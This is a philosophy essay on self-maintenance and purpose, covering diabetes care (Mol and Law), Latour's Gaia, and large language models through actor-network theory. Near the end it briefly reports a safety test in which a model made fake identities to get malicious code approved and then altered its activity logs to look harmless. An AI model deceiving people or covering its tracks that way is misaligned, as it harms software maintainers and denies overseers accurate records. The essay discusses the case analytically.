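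It does not help much with the thermostat either. The strip, switch and heater work together more dependably than the molecules in a Belousov–Zhabotinsky mixture, so if cooperation were enough for norms, the thermostat should have them. Moss would presumably answer that people assembled the parts to work together, and Virenque and Mossio give a similar reason for saying that a machine's purpose belongs to someone else.

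## Blood sugar in diabetes: a body kept going by people and devices

A healthy body controls its blood sugar with a feedback loop much like a thermostat's, except that the body also makes the parts of the loop. In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. People with the disease have to get insulin from outside the body, and they share the work of regulating their blood sugar with relatives, colleagues and devices. This makes diabetes a hard case for organizational theorists, who distinguish bodies that maintain themselves from machines that others maintain.

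John Law, a founder of actor-network theory, studied this work with the Dutch philosopher Annemarie Mol. *Embodied Action, Enacted Bodies* (Mol and Law, 2004) focuses on hypoglycemia, or blood sugar that is too low. Too much insulin causes it, and it can lead to coma and death.

### What an injection replaces

After a meal, glucose from the gut enters the blood. Beta cells in the pancreas respond by releasing insulin, which helps muscle and fat cells take in glucose and makes the liver and muscles store more of it as glycogen. Between meals, the beta cells release less insulin, and neighboring alpha cells release more glucagon, another hormone, which makes the liver turn glycogen back into glucose.

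Bich and colleagues trace how a beta cell detects the rise in blood sugar after a meal. The cell breaks down glucose from the blood and produces more ATP, a molecule that carries energy. The extra ATP closes potassium channels in the cell's membrane, which changes the voltage across the membrane and opens calcium channels. Calcium flows in and makes packets of stored insulin merge with the membrane and empty into the blood.

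A beta cell senses glucose as well as supplying insulin. An injection replaces only the supply, so someone has to check the blood sugar level and choose a dose. Insulin from beta cells also normally restrains the neighboring alpha cells. Once the beta cells are lost, alpha cells can release glucagon even when blood sugar is already high.

In organizational terms, the enzymes that build glycogen are first-order constraints because they act directly on the body's materials. Insulin changes how those enzymes work, which makes it a second-order constraint.

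### Measuring, feeling and eating

Mol and Law read textbooks, journals, leaflets, advertisements and autobiographies, observed diabetes clinics, and interviewed patients and professionals, mostly in the Netherlands. They could not follow patients for days and did not want to intrude, so they treated their interviewees as "(lay) ethnographers" who could report on their own practices. This is a reasonable way to learn what managing diabetes involves, but it can't show how common each practice is, and much of the detail comes from one patient, Miriam T.

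A Dutch textbook defines hypoglycemia in a diabetic patient as a blood glucose level under 3.5 millimoles per liter. In people without diabetes, the level ranges from 3 to 8. Mol and Law wanted to know what people do about hypoglycemia. We usually say that we *have* a body, which a doctor can examine, and that we *are* a body, which we feel from inside. Mol and Law added that we also *do* our bodies, through everyday activities such as eating and injecting insulin.

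Measuring blood sugar isn't always practical. One doctor sympathized with a road worker who did not prick his finger while standing in a dirty ditch. Some patients can feel a hypo (low blood sugar) coming without measuring, and training programs try to teach this by having people guess their level before they measure it. But these feelings can mislead. A fall from 15 to 8 feels bad even though 8 is not low, and one elderly woman responded to such falls by eating until she was back at 15.

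When Mol and Law asked Miriam T. what hypoglycemia was, she mostly described waking up at night, shivering and sweating, and sitting on the kitchen floor to eat yogurt with sugar. She also mentioned that her blood sugar level should be 6 or 7 at bedtime.

Her body's boundary looks "semi-permeable" in these stories. When she judged one evening that her blood sugar was low, she took into account the chili she had eaten, the extra insulin she had injected for the beans, and her work in the garden since. Mol and Law call this incorporation. They call the opposite movement "excorporation", as when her husband Josef noticed from her irritability that she needed to eat, sometimes before she noticed it herself. Josef and a few of her colleagues at a supermarket had learned to inject glucagon in case she fell into a coma. She kept dextrose in her car and on her bicycle, and said of these preparations,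 "That is me."

Mol and Law think the boundary still exists, because Miriam shivers and Josef doesn't, and nobody else can chew and swallow for her.

Mol and Law also deny that a body is whole simply by nature. "Keeping yourself whole is one of the tasks of life," they write, and a person who fails at it dies. Keeping blood sugar low protects the eyes, nerves and arteries over decades, but it makes hypos more frequent, and hypos may damage the brain. Cecilia H., who loved sports, found that an afternoon run could cause a hypo that night. Even careful patients get readings they can't explain.

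This is much closer to the idea of self-maintenance than anything Callon wrote about scallops or Latour about door-closers. An organizational theorist could accept nearly all of it as a description of how Miriam stays alive, but would ask which of the things that keep her alive she also keeps in existence.

### Insulin that the body does not make

On the organizational account, a part has a function only if the system it helps to maintain also produces it. Injected insulin fails this condition. *Regulation in ecological systems* lists five conditions that Bich and colleagues set for biological regulation. The first is that the living system makes the regulator itself, and injected insulin fails this one too. Insulin from Miriam's own pancreas would regulate her metabolism in this sense, but identical insulin from a pharmacy would not, although her muscle cells would respond to both in the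 same way.

Food and oxygen also come from outside the body, which uses them up as materials. Insulin is harder for the theory to account for because it acts as a constraint. Manufacturers make most of it with genetically engineered bacteria or yeast, so it does come from living cells, but not the patient's own.

An organizational theorist can reply that her body still has closure in its other parts. Her heart, liver, blood vessels and enzymes maintain one another, and closure does not require a body to supply everything it needs. Bich and colleagues describe a basic network in which the digestive system, the blood vessels and various organs all depend on the glucose they help to provide. No real organism runs on this network without regulation, but they think mice come close when experimenters have removed the action of both insulin and glucagon.

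According to this reply, injected insulin is an outside condition that Miriam depends on, as she depends on air. The theorist can also explain what is wrong with her. She has lost a function, and the injections supply its main effect without restoring it. This explanation matches how doctors think about the disease, and the reply is probably the best available.

Diabetes makes closure look less self-sufficient. Without any insulin, a person with established type 1 diabetes can die within days or weeks, so the remaining organs cannot maintain one another for long. But healthy people also depend on something their bodies cannot make. Two human enzymes need vitamin B12, which is made by bacteria and not by human cells. If relying on a constraint from outside were enough to destroy closure, healthy people would not have closure either.

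The theorist could instead credit the patient's own actions. Miriam injects herself much as a rabbit forages, using hands and a brain that her body maintains, and she adjusts the dose to what she has eaten, which restores some of the sensing her beta cells used to do. But she still obtains insulin rather than producing it, and not every patient does even that alone. A toddler with diabetes depends on a parent for every dose, and it would be strange to say that this makes the toddler's body less of a self-maintaining system than Miriam's.

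Doctors also decide what level patients should aim for, but unlike an owner setting a thermostat, they can get Miriam's target wrong, because a level of 2 is dangerous for her whatever anyone decides. Doctors lowered their targets after clinical trials showed that patients with lower levels had a better chance of long-term health. Bich and colleagues argue more generally that an organism keeps a variable steady only insofar as this helps it stay alive.

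The need to stay alive still leaves some choice about the target blood sugar level. A lower level reduces the risk of blindness in twenty years but increases the immediate risk of a coma, possibly while driving. One internist told Mol and Law that younger colleagues were too eager for tight control and gave too little thought to whether patients could manage it. The right balance depends partly on whether the patient drives, looks after small children or cannot bear to give up running. Organizational theorists can explain why both outcomes are bad for the patient, but their theory gives little help in weighing one risk against the other.

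### Does the living system extend past the skin?

Some theorists would still require a system to make its own regulators, but would look for a larger system that does so. In 2019 and 2020, the journal *Adaptive Behavior* published a debate about whether a living thing is the network of processes that sustains it or the body in which many of those processes take place. Virgo's *The necessity of extended autopoiesis* defends the first view, arguing that the network reaches beyond the body and that the body is a biological solution to the problem of keeping the network distinct from its surroundings and from other organisms.

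Mario Villalobos and Pablo Razeto-Barry had argued the opposite in the article that started the debate, *Are living beings extended autopoietic systems?* (2020). They held that living beings are discrete bodies, although they normally belong to wider autopoietic systems that include their environment.

In *Living beings as autopoietic bodies*, Villalobos (2019) replies to critics, some of whom had raised the case of an insulin device with a wireless link to a smartphone. He distinguishes control from production, by which he means chemical reactions that build, modify or destroy molecules. Autopoiesis is production. He argues that the device extends the patient's control of blood sugar beyond the skin, but not the chemical network that produces the patient. He treats an insect that breathes underwater from an air bubble attached to its abdomen in much the same way. The insect needs the bubble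 to live, but the bubble only carries oxygen and does not help hold the insect's cells together.

Villalobos is right about the device, but insulin is a harder case because its production has moved outside the body. A vat of yeast now carries out a chemical step that Miriam's pancreas used to perform. On Virgo's view, the vat could count as part of Miriam's network. It would then be hard to say where the network ends, because the yeast needs sugar, the factory needs electricity, and both need people to look after them. Stalder had the same trouble with actor-networks.

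The vat also differs from the pancreas in what it depends on. Miriam's blood fed her pancreas, which controlled the sugar in that blood, but the yeast gets nothing from her metabolism. Patients as a group help keep the factory open by paying for insulin, directly or through insurance. Each patient depends on some factory, but losing any one patient would hardly affect the factory.

Bich's *The problem of functional boundaries in prebiotic and inter-biological systems* presents such borderline cases as a current challenge for the theory of closure. From 2020 to 2023, Bich and Xabier Barandiaran led a project on them at IAS-Research, a group at the University of the Basque Country, with funding from the Spanish government. The project description, IAS-Research's *Outonomy* (2020), defines autonomy as a system's capacity to set up and follow the norms of its own functioning. It asks how this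 idea applies when the individual is hard to mark off, as in pregnancy or an animal together with its microbes. One of the project's four lines of research concerns how autonomous systems extend into their environment, including technology.

The project's central hypothesis is that processes beyond the individual both "affect and constitute" its capacity to govern itself. A meter clearly affects Miriam's ability to control her blood sugar, but it takes a further argument to show that the meter partly constitutes that ability. The project led to a book, *Outonomy* (2025), edited by Barandiaran and Etxeberria. In it, *Autonomy and Its Limits in Social-Ecological Systems* (Cabello, Merlo and colleagues, 2025) extends the discussion to ecosystems and the whole planet.

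In *I Act Therefore I Live?*, Tomczyk (2024) bases an argument on three conditions for agency from Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde. An agent must be a distinct individual, be a source of its own activity, and regulate that activity by its own norms. A tremor in Parkinson's disease, for example, starts inside the patient but is not the patient's action, because it serves none of the patient's goals.

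Tomczyk argues that a person and an artifact can together meet all three conditions if each continuously affects the other. They then form a new system that achieves something neither could alone. It does not matter where in the system the initiative comes from or that only one part is alive. Tomczyk makes a similar case for groups, whose members can also be guided by what they know about the group as a whole. The system's boundary depends partly on the observer's interests. A patient may regard a device as a tool, while someone studying how the task gets done may see the patient and device as a single system.

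Tomczyk concedes that the living person makes the combined system meet the conditions, and that without the person there would be no action for the sake of anything of value. This concession matters more than Tomczyk allows. Treating Miriam, her meter and her insulin as one system helps explain how her blood sugar stays within bounds. But if the whole system gets its norms from her, calling it an agent does not give the meter a purpose it lacked before.

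### The patient and the pump

An insulin pump makes the relation between person and device closer than a meter does. It delivers insulin through a thin tube under the skin, and newer pumps adjust the dose automatically using readings from a glucose sensor. Such a system takes over much of the sensing as well as the supply, and it affects the patient continuously, as Tomczyk requires. The control loop is complete, but the pattern of maintenance is different:

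```
Control (an arrow means "changes the state of")
  blood sugar --> sensor --> pump --> blood sugar

Maintenance (an arrow means "helps to maintain")
  factory --> pump --> heart <--> liver
```

The pump helps maintain the patient's organs, which maintain one another, but the patient's metabolism does not repair or rebuild the pump as its plastic and circuits wear out.

But patients do look after their pumps. They change the tubing and charge or replace the batteries, which they can do because the pump keeps them well. A diabetic engineer might even build a pump at home and make every spare part for it. The pump would then maintain the person who produces it. That seems close to meeting the definition of closure, which does not require production to be metabolic. An organizational theorist might have to accept that this pump has a function within the engineer's own organization, much as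 a web does within a spider's.

Even then, the pump would have a function the way a heart does, by being part of a system that has something at stake. It would not become a second system with purposes of its own. The engineer could also replace it with a better model or go back to syringes, and would lose nothing by throwing the old pump away.

Mol and Law's description relies on a distinction between what a device does and whom it is for, though they did not set out to draw it. They report a nurse's complaint that some meters have slots too narrow for trembling hands and displays too small for failing eyes. They observe that measurement goes wrong when a machine does not suit "the body it must serve", and they never suggest that the hands should suit the meter for the meter's sake. Their method is good at finding such problems, which would not appear in a diagram of either loop.

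If Miriam's meter breaks, she can go by how she feels or ask Josef. The meter will work just as well for somebody else if she dies.

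## Gaia: Latour on a planet that maintains itself

Miriam's body cannot make the oxygen it breathes, but photosynthesis in plants, algae and bacteria supplies nearly all the oxygen in the air. Living things together produce an outside condition that each of them depends on. Latour took up this idea late in his career, through the Gaia hypothesis, and it led him to write directly about self-maintenance.

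The British chemist and inventor James Lovelock and the American biologist Lynn Margulis developed the Gaia hypothesis in the 1970s and named it after the Greek earth goddess. It holds that living things together regulate parts of their global environment, including the chemistry of the air and oceans and perhaps the climate. Lovelock dated the idea to 1965, when he was helping NASA plan its search for life on Mars. The Earth's air contains oxygen and methane, which react with each other, so something must keep replacing them. In *Life on Earth is hard to spot*, Lenton, Dutreuil and Latour define Gaia as all living things on Earth plus their effects on the planet's habitability.

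Few scientists doubt that life has changed the air. Oxygen makes up about a fifth of it, and Lenton and colleagues report that without life there would be only a trace. The disputed part of the Gaia hypothesis is regulation. One proposed mechanism for regulating oxygen works through fire. When oxygen rises, fires become more common and reduce the vegetation on land. Plants help release phosphorus from rock, so less vegetation means less phosphorus. Photosynthesis needs phosphorus, so it slows, and oxygen stops rising.

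### Living things that make their own laws

Latour worked on Gaia with Timothy Lenton, who studies the climate and the Earth system. In *Extending the Domain of Freedom*, Latour and Lenton (2018) define freedom as autonomy, the capacity to obey one's own laws. Virenque and Mossio rely on the same etymology when they call an organism self-norming. They locate autonomy in a single organism, whereas Latour and Lenton attribute it to living things across the planet.

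Latour and Lenton begin with older ideas of nature, which explained the order of the living world by God's providence, mechanical laws or natural selection. In each, living things had to fit a frame they had not made, or die. Latour and Lenton credit Lovelock and Margulis with removing that frame. On this reading, living things created the conditions that let them last longer and spread further, and no higher order governs them.

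The phosphorus cycle is an example. Plants and plankton take up about 1,250 times as much phosphorus as the weathering of rock supplies. This is possible only because living things reuse the same atoms, with one organism's remains becoming another's nutrients. An organism that needs phosphorus therefore depends much more on other organisms than on fresh supplies from rock.

It is less clear that organisms obey their *own* laws. The cyanobacteria that first released large amounts of oxygen changed the chemistry of the planet's surface and poisoned many of the microbes already living there. Those microbes had to live under a law that other organisms had made, which fits poorly with Lovelock's description of Gaia, borrowed by Latour and Lenton, as a "very democratic entity". Living things taken together do obey their own laws, but this is awkward for Latour and Lenton because they also deny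 that living things form a whole.

Organisms also live under some conditions that none of them produced. The sun has slowly brightened over billions of years, and organisms can only respond to this. A cell, likewise, can only respond to some of the conditions around it.

### Three reasons why Gaia is not an organism

Lovelock sometimes compared Gaia to an organism and sometimes to a machine such as a thermostat. Latour and Lenton reject both comparisons. A machine has an engineer, but if the Earth broke down, they write, there would be "no Cape Kennedy and no Houston to turn to". Latour had said that the shuttle Columbia flew inside NASA, and on this account Gaia has no equivalent of NASA. This contrast between Gaia and a machine is very close to the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic purpose, although Latour and Lenton use it to keep purpose out of their account of Gaia. They associate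 purpose with a designer, whereas organizational theorists think a system can have purposes because it has no designer and has to maintain itself.

They give three reasons for rejecting the comparison with an organism.

**Gaia's surroundings are unlike those of an organism.** Animals eat other living things or their remains. Plants and algae make their own food from sunlight and inorganic matter, as Gaia does, but they constantly exchange matter with their surroundings. Gaia exchanges very little matter with space or the Earth's deep interior, and recycles most of what it uses. It also has no other Gaias to interact with.

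Gaia's interior is not uniform. Living things produce some minerals directly and others indirectly, by putting oxygen in the air, while a third group forms without any help from life. Some gases come only from organisms, but organisms do not use the noble gases that pass through the system. Gaia would also survive losing a pound of living matter, whereas Antonio in *The Merchant of Venice* would have died if Shylock had cut out a pound of his flesh.

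**Living things capture very little of the energy that reaches the Earth.** The Earth absorbs roughly 120 petawatts (120,000 trillion watts) of sunlight, and Latour and Lenton estimate that living things capture about 0.1 petawatts, less than a tenth of one percent. The Gulf Stream alone carries almost ten times as much energy in the form of heat.

Lenton and colleagues later estimated that photosynthesis captures about 264 terawatts, or 0.264 petawatts. Plants and other photosynthesizing organisms use around half of this themselves. The rest, which feeds other life, is close to the earlier figure.

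| Energy flow | Terawatts |
|---|---|
| Sunlight the Earth absorbs | about 120,000 |
| Heat the Gulf Stream carries | almost 1,000 |
| Power available from the circulation of the atmosphere | about 900 |
| Sunlight that photosynthesis turns into chemical energy | about 264 |
| Power driving the slow movement of the Earth's mantle | about 12 |

An organizational theorist would find some of these reasons stronger than others. Without other Gaias, there can be no ordinary natural selection among planets, but being the only one of its kind doesn't stop something from being an organism, since the last bacterium on Earth would still be one. The pound-of-flesh argument works better for distinguishing Gaia from Antonio than from an oak tree, which can easily lose a pound of wood.

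The energy figures do the least damage to the comparison. A constraint, such as the architecture of the heart, need not supply any of the energy it directs. If living things act on the climate as constraints, they could have a large effect while capturing very little energy. Latour and Lenton describe something like this. They write that living things use their small share of energy to change the air and to make particles on which clouds form, which alters how much sunlight the planet absorbs. Their figures do show that Gaia is not the same as the Earth system, which existed before life and will probably outlast it.

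### One Gaia that is not a whole

Latour and Lenton conclude that "there is one Gaia, but Gaia is not 'a whole.'" Gaia is one because all life on Earth has a common history, and its members are linked by the air, water and nutrients they share. It is not a whole because many different mechanisms connect its members, some tightly and some loosely, and none operates at every scale.

A forest recycles its nutrients efficiently, and natural selection can explain much of this because the organisms that benefit live close to those that do the work. The global climate is harder to explain this way. In 1981 the biologist W. Ford Doolittle objected that natural selection could hardly favor an organism for its effects on the atmosphere, because those effects might not be felt for thousands of generations and might then benefit other organisms.

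Latour and Lenton answer with two simpler mechanisms. In *sequential selection*, living things and the climate settle into one arrangement after another, and stable arrangements last longer than unstable ones. In *selection by survival*, the longer an arrangement lasts, the more time organisms have to evolve new traits, some of which make it more stable still. Boyle et al. (2025) add a theoretical account of how different versions of a biogeochemical cycle (the route an element takes through organisms, air, water and rock) could compete through their effects on climate. They also note that scientists have disagreed for decades about whether evolution tends to make a planet more or less habitable.

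These mechanisms could explain why the Earth has stayed habitable without anything aiming to keep it so, and they therefore do not give Gaia a purpose. Boulders on a hillside tend to be in stable positions because the unstable ones have already rolled down, but a boulder that rolls down tomorrow will not have failed at anything. Selection by survival goes further, because surviving systems can acquire new ways to persist and boulders cannot, but it still explains only why stable arrangements are common.

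Latour also had a more general reason to resist wholes. He and Lenton say that political thinkers have treated society in two ways, and that biologists borrowed both. In one, the whole comes first and assigns roles to its parts, as in the fable where the stomach and limbs each serve the body. In the other, individuals pursue their own ends and order emerges from their interactions. Latour and Lenton object that both place a second level above the individuals, and they would call it a "cop out" to explain Gaia as an emergent property.

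Margulis did not share this objection. Clarke (2019), in *Margulis, Autopoiesis, Gaia*, quotes her description of Gaia as "an emergent property of interaction among organisms", the planet and the sun. So Latour and Lenton partly came up with the idea they attribute to Lovelock and Margulis. It has more in common with Latour and Callon's 1981 essay, in which a large actor is a small one that has gained the authority to speak for others. Nobody has gained that authority over Gaia. Latour called Gaia an outlaw in his book of lectures, *Facing Gaia*, and also "the anti-system", a phrase that *Gaia Theory and the Anthropocene* quotes.

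Latour agrees with the organizational theorists that living things help to produce the conditions they need. He also sorts those conditions, which he did not do in his inventory of Columbia. Lenton and colleagues describe how to trace Gaia's boundaries by listing all living things, following their chemical and material connections outward, and keeping only the connections that affect habitability. They call the resulting network Gaia. They also ask what the Earth would be like if life had never influenced it, the same question an organizational theorist would ask about a cell. This question separates oxygen, which living things make, from argon, which they do not.

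Latour does not treat Gaia as a bounded whole that its parts serve. In the Amazon rainforest, for example, trees give off water vapor, which increases the rainfall that the forest needs to survive. Latour and Lenton could stop at describing this as living things making the conditions they live in. An organizational theorist would also ask whether giving off water is a function of the trees within a larger system that maintains them. If Gaia is not a whole, trees have no function within it, although a root still has a function within its tree.

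### Wolfe's objection

The literary theorist Cary Wolfe argued in 2020 that actor-network theory is too coarse to describe Gaia. Wolfe shared Latour's wish to avoid both a human-centered view and a picture of Gaia as a harmonious superorganism, and calls it "admirable" in *Jagged Ontologies in The Anthropocene, or, The Five Cs* (2023). But Wolfe objects that Latour had no theory to support it, because actor-network theory cannot account for how differently causes work in living and in merely physical systems.

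Wolfe relies on Stuart Kauffman, who compares cells with heat engines, a comparison that organizational theorists also use. Kauffman argues that no law lets anyone deduce how the biosphere will evolve. Astronomers can say in advance which quantities describe a planet's orbit. But when the lungs of some early fish evolved into swim bladders, which control buoyancy, living things gained a function that nobody could have listed beforehand, and the new organ changed what could evolve next. Wolfe adds that the organization of a living system and the activity of its parts influence each other.

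In *Jagged Ontologies*, Wolfe (2026) contrasts this view with "flat" ontologies, which give every kind of thing the same status. In Wolfe's "jagged" alternative, a living system's closure opens it to its environment, much as a bacterium's metabolism makes sucrose a food for it.

The objection is a fair criticism of the theory's basic vocabulary. In the minimal sense of agency, the Gulf Stream and a bloom of algae are both actors, since each makes a difference to the climate. The Gulf Stream handles far more energy, and generalized symmetry gives an analyst no reason to expect the algae to be more interesting.

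But Latour and Lenton do acknowledge the difference. They write that the way life uses energy "gives it unusual agency relative to abiotic climate processes", and they attribute this mainly to storing and processing information. They also compare a planet with life to one without, where there is no natural selection and no new traits can arise that help an arrangement persist. This is close to Kauffman's point. Wolfe's criticism of *Facing Gaia* applies less well to the paper with Lenton.

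The paper does not fully answer Wolfe, because the distinction comes from biology and Earth science, and actor-network theory has no term for it. (By then, Latour was also distinguishing between kinds of being in his philosophy.) Information is also an incomplete explanation, since a library stores a great deal of it without maintaining itself. An organizational theorist would say that the information in DNA matters because cells use it to make the parts that maintain them, including those that copy and repair DNA.

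Lenton and colleagues suggest a better explanation in their discussion of weathering. Certain rocks react with carbon dioxide and remove it from the air. The reaction speeds up in warm conditions, so a warmer planet loses more carbon dioxide and cools down. This feedback works like a thermostat and does not require life. No part of it needs the temperature to stay within limits, since the rocks would be unharmed if the oceans boiled. Plants make the reaction much faster, and heat can kill them, so a loop that includes plants has a part with that need. It would take a further argument to show that the planet has it too.

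### An attempt to model Gaia as autopoietic

Margulis thought the planet did have an organization of its own. She adopted Maturana and Varela's idea of autopoiesis, calling a bacterial cell the smallest recognizable autopoietic entity and Gaia the largest. She gave less weight than Lovelock did to feedback and control.

Rubin, Veloz and Maldonado (2021), in *Beyond planetary-scale feedback self-regulation*, tried to formalize this. A cell makes the membrane that encloses it, so they looked for a boundary that Gaia makes, and proposed the atmosphere. Living things produce its oxygen, much of its methane and many of the particles on which clouds form. The atmosphere in turn keeps the surface habitable for these organisms. For example, its ozone, which forms from oxygen, blocks harmful ultraviolet light.

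The comparison with a membrane is partly right. Lenton and colleagues describe how the ozone layer helps keep water vapor from rising to heights where sunlight would split it and the hydrogen would escape into space. Life therefore helps the planet keep its water. But gravity, which no organism produces, holds the air itself in place.

Rubin and colleagues then built a toy model of the Earth's chemistry with sixteen reactions, including photosynthesis, fermentation and the production of methane by microbes. They analyzed it with chemical organization theory, which looks for sets of substances that meet two conditions:

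1. The reactions among the substances produce nothing outside the set.
2. The reactions can run at rates that replace every substance at least as fast as they use it up.

Rubin and colleagues found four sets that met the first condition, three of which also met the second. They matched these three to successive stages of the Earth's history, with the largest set covering roughly the last half billion years. A separate theorem would have guaranteed that the networks were stable at any reaction speed, but it did not apply to the two larger sets. The researchers concluded that Gaia's long stability must depend on how its particular reaction pathways are linked.

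Rubin and colleagues regard their model as a proof of concept for an autopoietic Gaia, but it proves less than that because it includes the substances and leaves out the organisms. Its list of reactions labels photosynthesis as biotic, yet no reaction on the list produces a cell or an enzyme. The model tests for a circle of materials, as in a biogeochemical cycle. Rubin and colleagues themselves say in a footnote that such a cycle differs fundamentally from closure in living systems, which is a circle of operators or constraints.

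Another problem is that the model assumes a few substances, including glucose, flow in from outside. The smallest of the three self-maintaining sets consists only of these supplied substances. On the real Earth, living things produce nearly all glucose, so the model takes for granted one of the main products whose production it ought to explain.

### Closure among the Earth's cycles

Two preprints from 2026 look for closure of constraints at the scale of the planet. Both have to overcome Montévil and Mossio's argument that the water cycle lacks this closure. According to *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024), the water cycle has closure of processes but not necessarily closure of constraints.

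Moreno, El-Hani and Saborido (2026) revise the organizational approach in *From geochemical to biogeochemical cycles*. Moreno and Saborido helped write the 2009 account of function, which starts from the individual organism. They and El-Hani now argue that this starting point is too narrow. On their account, small closed systems appear first and persist. Under certain ecological conditions, these systems stabilize larger networks, which gradually turn purely geological cycles into cycles that run through living things. The larger networks can in turn stabilize parts that have no closure themselves.

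Moreno and colleagues conclude that ecological organization is "partly constitutive" of an organism's autonomy, not just its setting. This brings them closer to Latour, who wrote with Lenton that Margulis's work had made it impossible to separate any life form from its outside. On the 2009 account, oxygen has no function because the body does not produce it. But a larger system that includes plants does produce it, so an organizational theorist might now say that oxygen has a function in that system.

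Unlike Latour, who treats every dependence alike, closure theorists propose criteria for distinguishing closure from mere feedback. They also hold that larger networks form only under particular ecological conditions. Two species that affect each other's numbers would therefore not automatically form a closed system.

The other preprint, *Closure of Constraints in the Earth System*, goes further and argues that closure exists at the scale of the planet, in the Earth's biogeochemical cycles taken together but not in any single cycle. Each cycle maintains the flow and level of some element, and can do so only while the others are working. As an example of a stable state of this organization, the preprint gives the Quaternary, the current geological period, which began about 2.6 million years ago.

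One cycle can depend on another, as the nitrogen cycle depends on phosphorus. Some microbes can turn nitrogen gas into a form that other organisms can use, but this takes so much energy that it benefits them only where usable nitrogen is scarce. When phosphorus in the ocean rises, other organisms grow faster and use up the available nitrogen. The nitrogen-fixing microbes then do well and replace it, so the level of nitrogen follows the level of phosphorus.

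This is clearly mutual dependence of some kind, but a critic could say that it is only materials passing through organisms. A possible reply draws on the emphasis on levels. An animal uses up the oxygen it breathes, but the proportion of oxygen in the air hardly changes during its life. Over that time, the oxygen level could count as a constraint on what happens in the animal, and other parts of the system maintain that level. To establish closure, someone would still have to trace each of these dependences, as in the toy cell.

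If the argument succeeds, it brings the organizational view closer to Latour's on what organisms depend on, but takes it further from his on wholes. A set of cycles that can work only together is much like the unity that he and Lenton deny. A tree could then also have a function in the planet's organization.

Earlier attempts to apply closure to ecosystems ran into trouble because it is hard to say where one ecosystem stops and the next begins. The planetary preprint suggests that the whole planet may be easier to deal with. Latour and Lenton's first reason for denying that Gaia is an organism, that very little matter enters or leaves it, supports this suggestion. But they also say that Gaia's boundary depends on the time scale. To study what happens to carbon dioxide from burning coal over the next few years, we need to include the air, the oceans and living things, and over millions of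 years, the rocks as well. This should not trouble an organizational theorist, because constraints also depend on time scales.

The boundary between a rabbit and the planet may be harder to maintain. Montévil and Mossio hold that closure determines the boundaries between biological systems, and they attribute closure to the largest set of constraints that depend on one another. If the rabbit and the Earth's cycles both belong to one such set, this rule would make the planet the system and the rabbit a part of it, as an enzyme is part of a cell. Moreno and colleagues, who allow for closure at several scales, can say that the rabbit is also a system in its own right, but only by giving up the rule that only the largest set counts. The dependence is unequal in any case, since the rabbit would die within minutes without oxygen, while the oxygen cycle would hardly change without the rabbit.

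## A large language model: what keeps it in existence

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, depends on people and industries much more than they depend on it. This dependence is about as one-sided as the rabbit's dependence on the oxygen cycle.

A model's core is its weights, billions of numbers that determine how it continues a piece of text. The weights do nothing until software loads them onto specialized chips, which run in data centers that need a lot of electricity and cooling. A company sets the weights by training the model on an enormous amount of text, most of which people wrote for other reasons. The company's staff keep the service running, and paying users cover some or all of the cost.

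*Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) explains how a large language model is trained and used, taking as its example GPT-3, a model with 175 billion weights that OpenAI released in 2020. During training, the model repeatedly predicted the next word of a text, and an algorithm then adjusted the weights slightly to make the right word more likely. The training text came to about 300 billion words and pieces of words. The weights stay fixed when someone uses the finished model. It calculates a probability for each possible next word, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

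### The people behind the machine

According to *Bruno Latour and Artificial Intelligence* (Venturini, 2023), Latour devoted only one text to AI, a 1998 dialogue with the novelist Richard Powers. They discussed the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Powers asked how, if a mindless machine could pass by cheating, people could be sure that they were not cheating too.

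Latour replied by imagining a Turing test for shoveling. Anyone could tell a worker from an earth-moving machine, because the machine shifts tons instead of kilos. People build machines to make themselves collectively more powerful, so he saw no reason why this inequality should mean that machines were escaping from them. He also found the test unrealistic because it isolates a person from a machine, when the two are too intertwined to separate. He had made much the same point in 1997, after IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, when he said that one form of *Homo sapiens* had played another. Kasparov relied on a long tradition of chess, and the computer relied on a store of past games and the work of IBM's programmers.

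Venturini, who had published with Latour, applies this view to programs that generate text and images. Several things together made these programs possible, including text and pictures that people had posted online, graphics chips put to a new use, and low interest rates that made it easier to invest in experiments. The programs also need engineers, managers, investors and poorly paid workers who clean and label data. Early versions, trained on text from the web, repeated racist stereotypes and hate speech, and companies then added people to rate the programs' answers.

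Venturini concludes that AI is impressive because of these connections and will not break away from its makers, since "nothing ever breaks free from anything." On this account, the danger comes from the companies and their dependence on advertising. People will share the machine-made posts they expect recommendation algorithms to favor, and the most popular posts will be the most likely to influence the training of later models.

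Venturini thought that two chatbots could not improve by talking to each other, because no rule determines who has won a conversation, but companies have since automated much of this training work. Barandiaran and Almendros describe methods in which one model grades another's reasoning, or a model revises its own answers to fit a written list of principles. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a large model generate about 800,000 examples of reasoning to train smaller ones. But people wrote the principles and most of the text that the large model had learned from. This fits Venturini's broader claim that new training methods displace human work without removing it.

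The argument about escape is harder to accept, because a machine can depend on people for everything and still do what they don't want. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created several fake identities and tried to trick a software project's maintainer into approving malicious code. When challenged, the model altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It needed its chips, electricity and staff throughout. Venturini's list of helpers shows why the model could not have run without people, but not whether they could control it.

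*The Material Agency of a Large Language Model* (Puzio, 2025) also starts from actor-network theory and combines it with New Materialism, a family of theories that treat matter as active. Puzio traces the physical side of language models, which people often imagine as immaterial: the conditions of their production, the devices in which people encounter them, and their effects on users' bodies. The resulting network includes workers, technology companies and the natural environment.

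Puzio thinks most writers on the ethics of language models are wrong to ask whether a model has the properties that would make it an agent. Puzio would instead treat agency as relational, accept that there are many kinds, and study how they differ. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle also dispute that agency is purely a property of an individual.

Lungu (2025), in *Large Language Models as Revolutionary Media Objects*, calls language models "epistemic actants", meaning things that help produce knowledge. Lungu stresses that people can use them in ways their designers never planned, much as delivery workers have learned to turn the algorithms of food delivery platforms to their own advantage. A language model is clearly an actor in the minimal sense and a mediator in Latour's sense, since nobody can tell from a question exactly what the answer will be. Neither conclusion requires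 a special theory of AI, because a speed bump is also an actor in the minimal sense and a strong door spring can also be a mediator.

### Three conditions for agency

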